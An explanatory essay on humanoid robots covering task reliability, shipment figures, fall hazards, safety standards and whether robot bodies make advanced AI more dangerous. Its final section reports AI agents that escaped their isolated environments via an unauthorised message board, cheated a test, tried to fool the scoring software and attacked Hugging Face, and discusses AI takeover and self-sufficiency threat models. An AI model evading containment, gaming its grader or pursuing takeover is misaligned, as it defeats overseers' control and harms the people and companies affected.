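A video also hides the failures. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the robot succeeds at each step 90% of the time. It will complete the whole task in about 12% of attempts, so a company could expect to get a video with no mistakes in about eight takes. To be reasonably confident that the robot fails at less than 1% of steps, a viewer would have to watch it complete about 300 in a row without an error.

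Even 99% accuracy isn't enough for many jobs. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day with 99% accuracy will still make 100 mistakes a day. The table extends their example, on the assumption that a person needs one minute to fix each mistake.

| Movements that succeed | Mistakes per day | Time to correct them |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 400 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
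| 99% | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10 minutes |
| 99.99% | 1 | 1 minute |

At 96%, one robot would need a person's help for most of a shift. A robot that notices and corrects its own mistakes, as Apollo 2 did with some gaps in its trays, needs less help. Some mistakes also do far more harm than others. A misplaced bracket may delay a car, but giving a hospital patient the wrong medicine could kill them.

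Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that improving from 96% to nearly 100% on the Mercedes-Benz job may take longer than reaching 96% did, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Parada added that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a wide range of tasks. This trade-off is difficult for humanoids because versatility is the main reason to build them, while factories mostly pay for accuracy.

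### How many there are, and what they do

Rachman and colleagues take their figure of 5 million industrial robots from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association. Their projection of 82,000 humanoids for 2026 comes from Yano Research, a Japanese market research firm. If the projection is right, humanoid shipments would grow more than thirtyfold in two years, from about 2,500 in 2024.

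The 5 million robots in use were installed over many years, while the 82,000 humanoids are one year's shipments, so it is fairer to compare annual figures. Factories installed more than half a million industrial robots in 2024, or about 200 for every humanoid shipped. If installations stay at that level, the ratio in 2026 will be about six to one, making humanoids a small but no longer negligible minority of new robots.

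China alone is expected to produce over 100,000 humanoids in 2026, which is more than the worldwide shipment figure of 82,000. The two numbers may measure different things. Production includes robots that are still in storage at the end of the year and those that manufacturers keep for testing and data collection, while shipments include only robots sent to customers. The market is also growing so fast that a forecast from early in the year can be far too low by autumn.

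The count also depends on what qualifies as a humanoid. In a draft guideline in August, China's industry ministry defined humanoids as robots with human-like form and capabilities that can do complex tasks autonomously. According to Xinhua's summary, the definition doesn't mention legs, so a robot with a torso on wheels could count. The ministry says Chinese companies have developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half of the world's total. This doesn't prove that both numbers are right, but either would be only about 2% of the industrial robots in use.

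The Economist reports that Counterpoint, a research firm, found that more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research. If that share holds for the year, fewer than 33,000 of the projected 82,000 humanoids will go to other uses, including ordinary work. Performing was ASIMO's main job, and The Economist concludes that it is in effect the only job humanoids now do on any scale.

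Data collection is a stranger category, because the customer buys robots to make robots better. In San Francisco, a start-up called Asimov pays people to wear sensors while they work and sends a cleaner covered in sensors to people's homes. The first three hours are free and later visits start at $10 an hour, presumably because recordings of a new home are worth more than a second set from the same one. Its rival Tau Robotics sends a humanoid to clean and charges $60 an hour. These prices show that companies value the data, but not that a humanoid can clean a home for less than a person can.

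In June, China's government started a programme to move humanoids into ordinary work. It aims to have them in regular use in selected settings by the end of 2026, with the capacity to deploy them on a scale of 10,000 units. That would be a serious test of the human form if someone also records how often the robots fail and what the same work costs with other machines.

The Economist expects the first real jobs for humanoids to be of low value and low intensity, perhaps in homes. This makes some sense, because a robot that takes all afternoon to tidy a room and needs help once a day could still be useful there. Remote operators could also help. Some companies already employ people in low-wage countries to watch over small fleets of partly autonomous delivery vehicles. A humanoid that is right 99% of the time might be profitable with similar supervision, though the customer would be paying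 partly for human labour.

### Humanoids without legs

The Economist calls Reflex's robot a humanoid, although it has pincers instead of hands and a wheeled base instead of legs. Brooks also calls Baxter and Sawyer humanoids. His former company sold these factory robots by the thousand, though neither had legs and Sawyer had only one arm.

Brooks expects humanoids that look less human to become normal within about fifteen years. He predicts that they will first get wheels in place of feet, and that versions with one, two or three arms will follow. Some will have five-fingered hands, but many will have two-fingered grippers or suction cups. They may have cameras in their hands, or low on the body to watch the ground. He predicts that people will still call all of them humanoids, and that investors will have lost a great deal of money on today's designs.

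This future would benefit Brooks's own company, but the technology it needs already exists and fits the evidence from the factories fairly well. Arms at human height can reach existing shelves and benches, and a model such as DeepMind's can control both grippers and fingers. On a level floor, wheels can replace 12 leg joints and give the arms a steadier base.

The change in meaning also makes forecasts about humanoids hard to check. If millions of robots with a wheeled base, two arms and two cameras are at work in 2040, Musk could say that humanoids have succeeded, and Brooks could say that he was right about them.

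## The physical danger of walking robots

A two-legged robot needs power to keep its balance, even when it stands still. Pressing the red emergency-stop button, a common safety device in factories, can therefore cause an accident by cutting the power and making the robot fall.

On an ordinary industrial arm, the emergency stop button cuts power to the motors and applies brakes that lock the joints, so the arm quickly stops and stays in place. Cutting the power to a walking robot makes it fall. If its joints go slack, it folds at the knees and lands roughly where it stood. If brakes lock the joints, it topples like a pole, and the head of an adult-sized robot lands almost two metres from its feet. A worker who presses the button because the robot has trapped a colleague's hand could make the robot fall on that colleague.

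Engineers call an immediate power cut a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the machine brings itself to rest before the power goes off, which could give a walking robot a few seconds to kneel or sit down. But this requires a working battery, sensors and software, and someone may be pressing the stop button because one of them has failed.

### Stiff legs and sudden corrections

Brooks describes another hazard, caused by how today's humanoids keep their balance. Human legs are springy, and the tendons store energy at one step and return it at the next. Most humanoids have stiff limbs and powerful motors instead. When the robot stumbles, the motors put a large amount of energy into the legs to restore its balance. If this works, the legs get rid of the extra energy by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds.

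If the robot falls anyway, its feet may have nothing to push against. Suppose the motors push hard enough to accelerate a 60 kg body at 2 m/s². If the same force acts only on a 10 kg leg in the air, the leg accelerates at 12 m/s². After 0.3 seconds, it is moving at 3.6 m/s and can hit a person in its way with about 65 joules of energy, as much as a 3 kg brick that has dropped 2.2 m.

Brooks was once too close to a Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, when it fell, and he has not gone near a walking one since. He advises people to stay at least 3 m away from any full-size walking robot. He doesn't say why he chose that distance, but it seems reasonable, because a robot 1.8 m tall can reach about 2.3 m from its feet if it falls with an arm stretched out, and it may stagger a step or two first.

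A circle with a radius of three metres covers 28 square metres, which is larger than most kitchens. Anyone who follows this advice can't share most kitchens with a full-size walking robot or have one help them out of bed.

### How the danger grows with size

Many people, including Brooks, have felt quite safe standing next to a small humanoid. He warns that this is little evidence that a larger one is safe. Multiplying every length of a robot by s multiplies its volume and mass by s³. Moving a limb with the same acceleration then takes s³ times the force. Brooks concludes that the energy also rises by a factor of s³, so a robot twice as tall would need eight times the energy.

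Energy is force multiplied by distance, so Brooks's figure is right if the limb moves through the same distance in both robots. In a fall, the distance grows too, because a taller robot has its centre of mass higher up:

E = mgh, which grows by s³ × s = s⁴

A falling robot releases energy equal to mgh, where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height through which its centre of mass drops. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions and density, falls with 16 times the energy because it has eight times the mass and its centre of mass drops twice as far.

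The table applies the formula to ASIMO, DRC-HUBO (which won the 2015 disaster competition) and P2 (Honda's heavy predecessor of ASIMO). The results slightly overstate the energy because the calculation places the centre of mass at half the robot's height and has it drop all the way to the floor.

| Robot | Height | Mass | Energy of a fall | Drop that gives a 20 kg sack the same energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
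| ASIMO (2011) | 130 cm | 48 kg | 306 J | 1.6 m |
| DRC-HUBO | 180 cm | 80 kg | 706 J | 3.6 m |
| P2 | 182 cm | 210 kg | 1,875 J | 9.6 m |

An ASIMO enlarged to 180 cm in the same proportions would weigh 127 kg and fall with 1,125 joules of energy, 3.7 times as much as the original. DRC-HUBO falls with only 2.3 times as much energy as the original ASIMO because its builders made it light for its height. Engineers can therefore avoid part of the increase, but not all of it, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows by s², while the weight it carries grows by s³. As Brooks points out, a much larger robot needs proportionally thicker legs, which add more weight.

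The speed of a fall depends much less on size. The top of a stiff pole of length L hits the ground at √(3gL), which gives 6.2 m/s for a robot of ASIMO's height and 7.3 m/s for one of 180 cm. The larger robot is more dangerous mainly because it is heavier. From a tilt of 8°, it takes about 1.1 seconds to reach the floor, so a bystander who is looking elsewhere has hardly any time to move.

A person who weighs as much as DRC-HUBO also falls with about 700 joules of energy, and people who fall on someone rarely kill them. But a robot has metal edges instead of a soft body, and at present it is much less skilled at falling than people, who usually twist, grab something or put out their hands. In both cases, the floor normally absorbs much of the energy.

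### Incidents and allegations in 2025 and 2026

Most reports of humanoids hitting people come from short videos that spread online. The table lists several, along with claims from a lawsuit against the humanoid maker Figure.

| Date | What happened | Harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | impact tests at Figure measured very high forces | none | allegation, which Figure denies |
| 2025 | a Figure robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee | damaged door | allegation, which Figure denies |
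| June 2026 | a humanoid kicked a small child at a show in China | no serious injury | on video |
| August 2026 | a robot in training hit a wall and fell in a shower of sparks | robot damaged | on video |
| September 2026 | a humanoid kicked its developer at a demonstration in China | none | on video |
| 2026 | a shop robot in Russia made kicking movements at a customer | none reported | on video, cause unclear |

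A robot in a blue wig, presumably a Unitree G1, was performing martial arts in Xinjiang with a child standing beside it. According to Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026), a roundhouse kick hit the child in the stomach, and the child doubled over in pain. Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If so, the organisers were at fault for letting a child stand within reach. A robot running a stored routine will kick whether or not anyone is there, a problem Jim Fan calls the blind gymnast.

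*This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a robot that ran into a wall while training for a competition in China. It landed on its back and gave off sparks. A hard fall can also damage the large battery that a humanoid carries.

The kick in September knocked the remote control out of the developer's hand, and he dodged a second kick. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) reports this case and the Russian one, which happened in an electronics shop in Saratov. A customer pushed the shop's robot, which soon moved towards him and made several kicking movements until employees stepped in. The recording doesn't show that the robot decided to attack, although viewers compared the scene to the *Terminator* films. The robot's program may have reacted to the push, or someone may have been controlling it remotely.

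The most serious claims come from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety. He sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that it dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). His complaint, as summarised in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, says that in impact tests the robot moved at superhuman speed and struck with twenty times the force that causes pain. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that the robot struck a refrigerator and left a gash about 6 mm deep in its steel door.

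*'Skull-Cracking Force'* (Kalil, 2025) reports further allegations from the complaint, including that one robot came within two feet (60 cm) of kicking a person in the head. The complaint also alleges that employees stood close to the machines without the required barriers or reliable emergency stops. It alleges that Figure dropped a planned safety certification of the emergency stop, and that it removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

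Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that it will disprove his "falsehoods" in court. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls* reports that he is seeking damages and a jury trial. Both sides have money at stake, and in June 2025 Gruendel publicly praised Figure's "safety-forward approach", though mainly when discussing its battery. His claim about force should be fairly easy to check at a trial, because the tests produced measurements. Even if he is right about the highest force the robot can produce, it might hit someone less hard during ordinary work, when its software may limit its speed.

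No robot fell on anyone in these cases. These reports can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because people share videos of spectacular failures but not of the thousands of hours in which nothing happens. Minor injuries inside companies may also never become public.

### The record of ordinary industrial robots

Robots that look nothing like people have killed workers for decades. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found 41 deaths in records of fatal workplace accidents. About 83% of them involved robots fixed in one place. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, often during maintenance on the robot.

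The physical danger of a robot has little to do with whether it looks human. In November 2023, a robot arm that lifted boxes of peppers at a plant in South Korea seized a technician who was checking its sensor and crushed him against the conveyor belt. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, also mentions that warehouse robots have led to injuries and fires.

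Far fewer accidents are known to involve humanoids, but there are also far fewer humanoids, and most have never done ordinary work. If an average of 150,000 industrial robots were in use in the United States over the 26 years that Layne studied, the 41 deaths he found amount to about one a year for every 95,000 robots. At that rate, the 82,000 humanoids projected for 2026 would cause fewer than one death in their first year, so a year without deaths would not show that they are as safe as robot arms.

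Legs change where people are at risk, because a walking robot's danger zone moves with it. A fixed arm can hit people only within its reach, so a fence around that area keeps everyone outside safe from it. The maintenance deaths are also relevant to humanoids, since someone has to approach a robot that has fallen over, perhaps without knowing whether its motors are still on.

### Fences, speed limits and robots that sit down

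A fence is still the most dependable safeguard, because it works even if the robot's software fails. A commenter on Brooks's essay who appears to work for Agility points out that factories already accept fenced work areas for other robots, so a humanoid can start work in one without new rules. Brooks objects that if a humanoid has to stay behind a fence, its owner might as well buy a special-purpose machine.

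In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that humanoids from several companies should be working outside safety fences within 18 months. He quotes Erikk Cass, who thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car makers in collecting failures and learning from them. Cass's company, iMerit, prepares training data and so sells that kind of work, but he is right that children, pets and clutter make homes much less predictable than factories.

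Another common remedy is for robots to slow down near people. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s close to people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). That is about half the speed of a stroll. A speed limit gives people more time to get out of the way and makes collisions milder. An 80 kg robot walking at 1 m/s carries 40 joules of energy from its forward motion, and halving its speed reduces this to 10. But slowing down has almost no effect on the energy of a fall, which is about 700 joules for the same robot.

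Slowing down solves much more of the problem for a fixed arm than for a walking robot. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that a Finnish testing company had certified its MR-1 arm for use without a fence. The arm can move at up to 10 m/s, but it slows down when its sensors detect people nearby. Once it has slowed or stopped, it is safe to stand beside because its bolted-down base keeps it from falling over.

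In September 2026, Agility presented Digit 5, a humanoid that does more than slow down. It continuously looks for people with its cameras and other sensors. Depending on where it detects someone, it moves aside, stands still or sits down. In Tangermann's account of the promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

A walking robot can reduce the danger of a fall by sitting down when someone approaches. If the centre of mass of an 80 kg robot drops from 90 cm to 40 cm, the energy of a fall drops from about 700 to 310 joules. Sitting also gives the robot a wider base, and if it is stable without power, someone can safely press the emergency stop. But a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers three metres in about two seconds, and in that time the robot has to detect them, choose a response and lower itself. This is harder when the robot is carrying a load. Digit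 5 can lift 50 pounds (23 kg), and a box of that weight held 1.2 m above the floor adds about 270 joules to the energy of a fall.

The method also reduces the time the robot can work. In a quiet warehouse the robot might sit down a few times a day, but in a busy corridor it could spend most of its shift kneeling. Nurses and carers could not use a robot that works this way, because their work requires it to stay upright and touch someone.

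Softer limbs would reduce the harm in a collision. If a leg with 50 joules of energy stops within 1 cm, the average force is 5,000 newtons. Padding or a springy joint that increases the stopping distance to 5 cm reduces the force to 1,000 newtons. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and listed yielding joints among the main research trends, along with control methods that cope with falls and broken parts.

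A soft joint is harder to position exactly, and Brooks says the learning methods behind today's walking robots depend on a stiff body. Older versions of Digit had fibreglass springs in their legs. The commenter who seems to be from Agility says motors can now imitate these springs, which makes the robot easier to build and control. But a motor needs power and working software to imitate a spring, while a real spring or a layer of foam works without them.

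A wide wheeled base removes the most distinctive hazard of walking robots, which is falling when the power fails. Brooks notes that even wheeled robots have trouble getting safety approval, though they are inherently safer than a machine that can fall on people. Wheeled robots can still run into someone, and their arms can hit as hard as a humanoid's. A robot that balances on only two wheels can also fall if it loses power.

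### The unfinished safety standard

BSI, the British standards organisation, explains that existing international standards leave a gap for walking robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot moving around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks in factories and excludes machines that actively balance. ISO 13482 covers service robots outside industry.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill the gap. The standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs, wheels or arms they have. According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, the experts had trouble agreeing on what a humanoid is and grouped the robots by how they stay upright instead.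 The same rules therefore apply to humanoids, four-legged robots and two-wheeled balancing robots, but not to a humanoid torso on a stable wheeled cart.

ISO approved the project in May 2025. The text was still a working draft that June, according to ISO's *Robotics — Part 1* (2025). By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, an early version that the committee reviews and can still change considerably. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the group aimed to publish around May 2028, which she called fast for a standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part.

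If Koetsier's timetable is right, humanoids will begin to work outside safety fences about a month before the standard is published. Sárosi also found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Franklin points out that standards are not laws, but that companies have little choice but to follow them once customers or regulators demand certification.

The new standard would not apply to most of the incidents in the table above. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, not shows, shops or homes. It also excludes robots that travel only under an operator's control, as some performing robots do. A planned second part will cover how companies set up the robots for particular jobs.

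China is moving faster on some standards. Xinhua reports that the industry ministry wants at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including some on safety. But the six that take effect in 2027 deal mostly with ability. They require robots to walk at least 1 m/s on flat ground and to succeed in at least 90% of one-armed grasps of rigid objects, but meeting these requirements doesn't make a robot safe to stand next to.

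### Errors of the controlling software

A robot with perfect balance can still hurt someone if its software chooses the wrong action. In 2025 Andrew Hundt of Carnegie Mellon University, Masoumeh Mansouri of the University of Birmingham and colleagues published a study of language models that could direct robots, and concluded that such robots risk discriminating, acting violently and breaking the law. According to Raja's *Discrimination, violence and unlawful actions*, one model in the study suggested that a robot should show disgust towards people of certain religions, and two approved taking intimate photographs of someone without consent.

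Neither researcher thinks humanoids are safe enough for public use yet. Hundt believes regulating the AI systems would make the risk manageable, and he compares it to the danger cars pose to someone crossing a street.

The testing company Robocurve gave robots hazardous instructions and found that they exceeded an accepted level of risk in 27% of tests, according to Știrile ProTV. When the researchers blurred the camera images, the figure rose to 88%. A dirty lens or poor light in a home might have a similar but probably weaker effect.

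Google DeepMind says that Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that ran Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz, can recognise people, babies and pets, as well as risks from fire and chemicals. The company says the model is meant to steer the robot around them, refuse dangerous instructions and ask a person for help when necessary. The same software could make a robot arm or a wheeled robot safer, since robots of any shape can hit people or follow dangerous instructions. A walking robot that uses it could still lose its balance and fall while avoiding someone.

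## Whether a human shape makes advanced AI more dangerous

In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". A month later Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. Hawking's sentence did not mention robots, but Quartz's *Robots are getting more like us and famous scientists are concerned* reported both warnings beneath a photograph of one. It then listed that month's advances, including a new version of the humanoid Atlas that walked without a power cable, 100 small humanoids that danced in unison, and an android at a trade-show stand. The only item without a robot body was a program that taught itself to play Super Mario. The article ended with a joke about a humanoid army.

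The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* quotes the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind" and says such articles wrongly suggest that researchers fear machines becoming conscious, turning evil and having robot bodies. A driverless car injures a pedestrian just as badly whether or not it feels anything, and people who build a dam may drown a colony of ants without hating ants. These researchers worry about a very capable system whose goals conflict with ours, whether or not it has a body.

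### Why a body may be unnecessary

The institute's argument has roughly these steps:

1. An AI system can do great harm only if it can influence the world.
2. A sufficiently capable system could gain that influence through computers, money and people.
3. It could reach all of these over a network.
4. A robot body is therefore not necessary for great harm.

Most of the dispute is about the second step. The institute imagines such a system inventing new weapons and manipulating markets, leaders and hired helpers. It adds that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. The comparison is somewhat weak, because people also need hands to cage a tiger, and software would need someone to do the physical work for it.

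An advanced AI could also take control of existing machines. Computers already control cars, aircraft, pacemakers and power grids, so one without a body of its own could still do physical damage.

Some evidence for the part about computers comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt’s (2026) summary of the same title, about 1,200 agents in separate, supposedly closed-off environments used an unauthorised message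 board. They found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting it.

So programs without bodies can cooperate to break into a real company. But these agents were trying to get a better test result, and the attack is not evidence that they wanted to hurt people or could have taken control of anything larger. They also depended on OpenAI for their computers and electricity. We learn little from the case about money or persuasion, which would matter a great deal to a system that needed people to act for it.

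Even if every step of the argument is right, it shows only that an advanced AI doesn't need a body to be dangerous. A body could still make it more dangerous by giving it more ways to do harm.

### Software that depends on people

An AI system needs electricity, replacement chips and repairs, and people still do much of the work of providing them. If it killed everyone, or if enough people refused to work for it, its computers would eventually stop. General-purpose robots could remove this dependence on people. This is a better reason to worry about robots than any in the 2015 headlines, and it applies even if the robots aren't evil, conscious or particularly strong.

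In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR proposes defining self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and keep growing without any people. Such a population would need robots to run its mines, power stations and chip factories as well as its data centres. Cotra thinks this is plausible within five to ten years.

Cotra defends a similar forecast against the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee). She thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

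Much of their disagreement is about why today's humanoids aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is software, which has been improving quickly. Lee puts more weight on hands, batteries and repairs. He points out that a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor failed every week would be uneconomical however good its software was. He also remembers visiting a sidewalk delivery robot company and concluding that the robots would soon be everywhere. Six years later, the company had grown a lot, but the robots were still not everywhere.

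Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if every employee of the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this kind of expertise, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could relearn the rest by experiment, though neither of them can point to a comparable case.

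A hostile AI system may also not need to be completely self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If automation reduced that number to a few thousand, a hostile system could perhaps coerce them or find enough volunteers. Lee agrees that an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he doubts that thousands would be enough, because different people have to be on site for jobs such as fixing a broken machine at a mine in Chile or crawling under a floor to connect a cable.

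The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that, on the way to a robot economy, superintelligent systems might coach unskilled human builders through their phones. He expects countries to pursue a robot economy for the economic and military advantages, and he thinks the likely result is that AI takes over and humanity dies out.

Cotra says self-sufficiency seems to be required for AI systems to carry out the complete extinction of humanity, but depending on people only gives a system a reason not to destroy them. A system that planned badly might destroy them anyway, and a person might use AI to cause a catastrophe without caring what happened to the computers afterwards. Dependence also does little to prevent harms that leave the power stations running.

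Robots could change the balance of power even if AI always did what its owners wanted. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this has helped to hold rulers to account. A government with automated factories and weapons would need its citizens much less. Binder compares such a government to a state that lives on oil revenue. His concern is about who owns the robots, so it would apply even if none of them looked human.

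### How fast robots could multiply

A few thousand robots couldn't run an economy, so the argument from dependence applies only if there are very many of them. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates that factories could be making about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years, if robots became good enough to replace human workers. Car makers produce about 90 million vehicles a year, which at 1,500 kg each is 135 billion kg of machinery. Todd assumes that a robot weighs 80 kg and that converting car factories to make robots would halve their capacity, which gives roughly 840 million robots a year.

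His estimate of their cost is based on experience with other products. If each doubling of production lowers the cost by 20%, ten doublings would cut a price of $100,000 to about $10,000. A $10,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour before maintenance, electricity and computing. Todd expects the total eventually to fall below $1 an hour. In his much slower scenario, robot makers can't use car factories and double their output every year from 10,000, which means they need 17 years to reach a billion.

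Weight is a crude measure of what a factory can make, because a car body contains a lot of pressed steel while a humanoid has dozens of small, precise joints. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, examines which parts would run out first. Cameras and batteries are plentiful, but reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint, are harder to supply. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so current production would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year even if nobody else bought any. More dexterous hands would need more gears.

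Gear makers can expand, and Denain and Rivière think a rush of demand at the end of 2027 could lift humanoid production to between 5 and 10 million a year by the end of 2030. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable. Making ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, and at the same ratio, Todd's figure of a billion a year would take about 2,000.

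The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Todd allows more time and relies on converted factories. Commenting on a copy of Todd's essay, *How quickly could robots scale up*, Kokotajlo suggests wartime aircraft production as a guide. Aircraft production grew about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. Robot production of 10 million in 2030 would have to grow tenfold in each of the next two years to reach a billion in 2032, and by then the easy gains would presumably be over.

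These estimates assume that people still run the factories. Binder used American government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate how fast the economy could grow if AI could do all human work and industry could produce its own workers. Output could double about once a year, or in somewhat under two years once he allowed for construction time. Today most output goes to consumption because there aren't enough workers to staff many more factories. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar similarly estimated that robots and the factories that make them could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology, after a first stage in which AI directs human workers.

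| Estimate | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, fast case | car factories switch to robots | about 1 billion robots a year, perhaps within five years |
| Todd, slow case | output doubles yearly from 10,000 | 1 billion robots a year after 17 years |
| Denain and Rivière | demand surges at the end of 2027 | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 |
| Binder | AI can do all human work | the whole economy doubles about once a year |

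Binder's result is striking, but the tables can only show how fast such an economy would grow, not whether anyone can build it, because they record how much aluminium an aircraft factory buys but not what its mechanics know. He also considers that some jobs may resist automation. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of people. That is a good reply to the economic objection but a much weaker one to the argument about dependence, since the people doing the twentieth task could still stop work.

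Forecasts by companies and banks also warrant some caution. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* lists Tesla's plan to make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, and a Morgan Stanley forecast that over a billion humanoids could exist by 2050. Bank of America's more modest forecast of 18,000 shipments in 2025 came close to Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000 produced that year.

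### Robots that assemble robots

Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others of its kind. In an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times in December 2026, he argues that AI can already plan complex work, so once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous movements, the software to combine them will already exist.

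Gajewski may be right about a demonstration. But even with a 99.9% success rate per operation, a robot would complete a 1,000-operation assembly without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Gajewski also runs a company that would benefit if investors believed him.

Assembly is also only the last stage of making a robot. If 1,000 robots each built one copy a month, and every copy did the same, there would be more than 500,000 robots after nine months. By then they would have used more planetary reducers than the world currently produces in a year. To continue, they would need robots that could make gears, then the steel and machine tools, and also chips. The loss of chip workers that Lee describes would become a problem long before the robots ran out of metal.

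Denain and Rivière point out that robot arms already do some of the work of building robots. They expect the effect on growth to become important only after companies have deployed large numbers of capable machines. An arm fixed beside a conveyor can assemble other arms, so this kind of reproduction would not depend on a human shape.

### Arms, drones, cars and humanoids

Whether a human shape adds to the danger depends on what a hostile AI system or owner would use the robots for. The table uses production figures from Denain and Rivière.

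| Machine | Made in 2025 | What it could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 570,000 | make goods, weapons and other robots | usually fixed in place |
| Drone | 16 million | watch or attack over long distances | small loads, short flights |
| Wheeled robot | 33 million | mostly clean floors | few have arms |
| Four-legged robot | 81,000 | inspect and patrol rough ground | few have hands |
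| Humanoid | 16,000 | use rooms and tools made for people | few, slow and unreliable |

A humanoid robot would be an odd choice for violence alone. A 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h has about 145,000 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 200 times as much as an 80 kg humanoid releases when it falls over. Cars are also already common, although most still need a driver. A drone can fly over a locked gate that would stop a car or a humanoid.

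Who controls a robot can matter more than how strong it is. If a company runs 100,000 robots on the same software and can update it over a network, one faulty update or one break-in could affect them all at once. The same is true of cars and drones. Someone who took control of a welding robot could damage the cars in front of it and not much else. An intruder could do much more with a machine that has arms, moves around and learns new tasks, but such a machine could have wheels instead of legs.

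The human form has its clearest advantage in power stations, mines and repair workshops, which keep everything else running. These places have ladders, narrow passages and hand tools, so an AI that had to take over existing ones quickly would benefit from human-shaped robots. For this reason, Lee believes replacing people completely would require humanoids. He expects cheaper, specialised machines to do most automated work, leaving people to carry parts and fix what breaks. If humanoids remained rare, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential.

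Binder disagrees about the shape. The automated economy he describes consists mostly of robot arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators, and arms on moving bases. An electric screwdriver has a trigger because people have fingers, but an engineer can mount the same tool directly on a robot. Cotra also says she would watch how much work machines take over, whether or not they are specialised.

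How much a human shape would help an advanced AI depends largely on how much time it has. An AI that could spend ten years building new mines and factories could design them for whatever robots it had, but one that had to use today's buildings next month would benefit from robots with legs and hands. Human shape would therefore matter most in a fast transition, when there would also be the fewest humanoids to use.

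The other possible advantage of a human shape is trust. People might be more willing to let a humanoid into a nursing home, or to follow its instructions, than they would be with a machine on tracks, although experiments on overtrust don't show a consistent effect of human shape. A persuasive system can also reach far more people by phone than by sending a robot to each door. The image of the dangerous humanoid may mislead people if they look for a metal body and ignore software that has access to their company's accounts.

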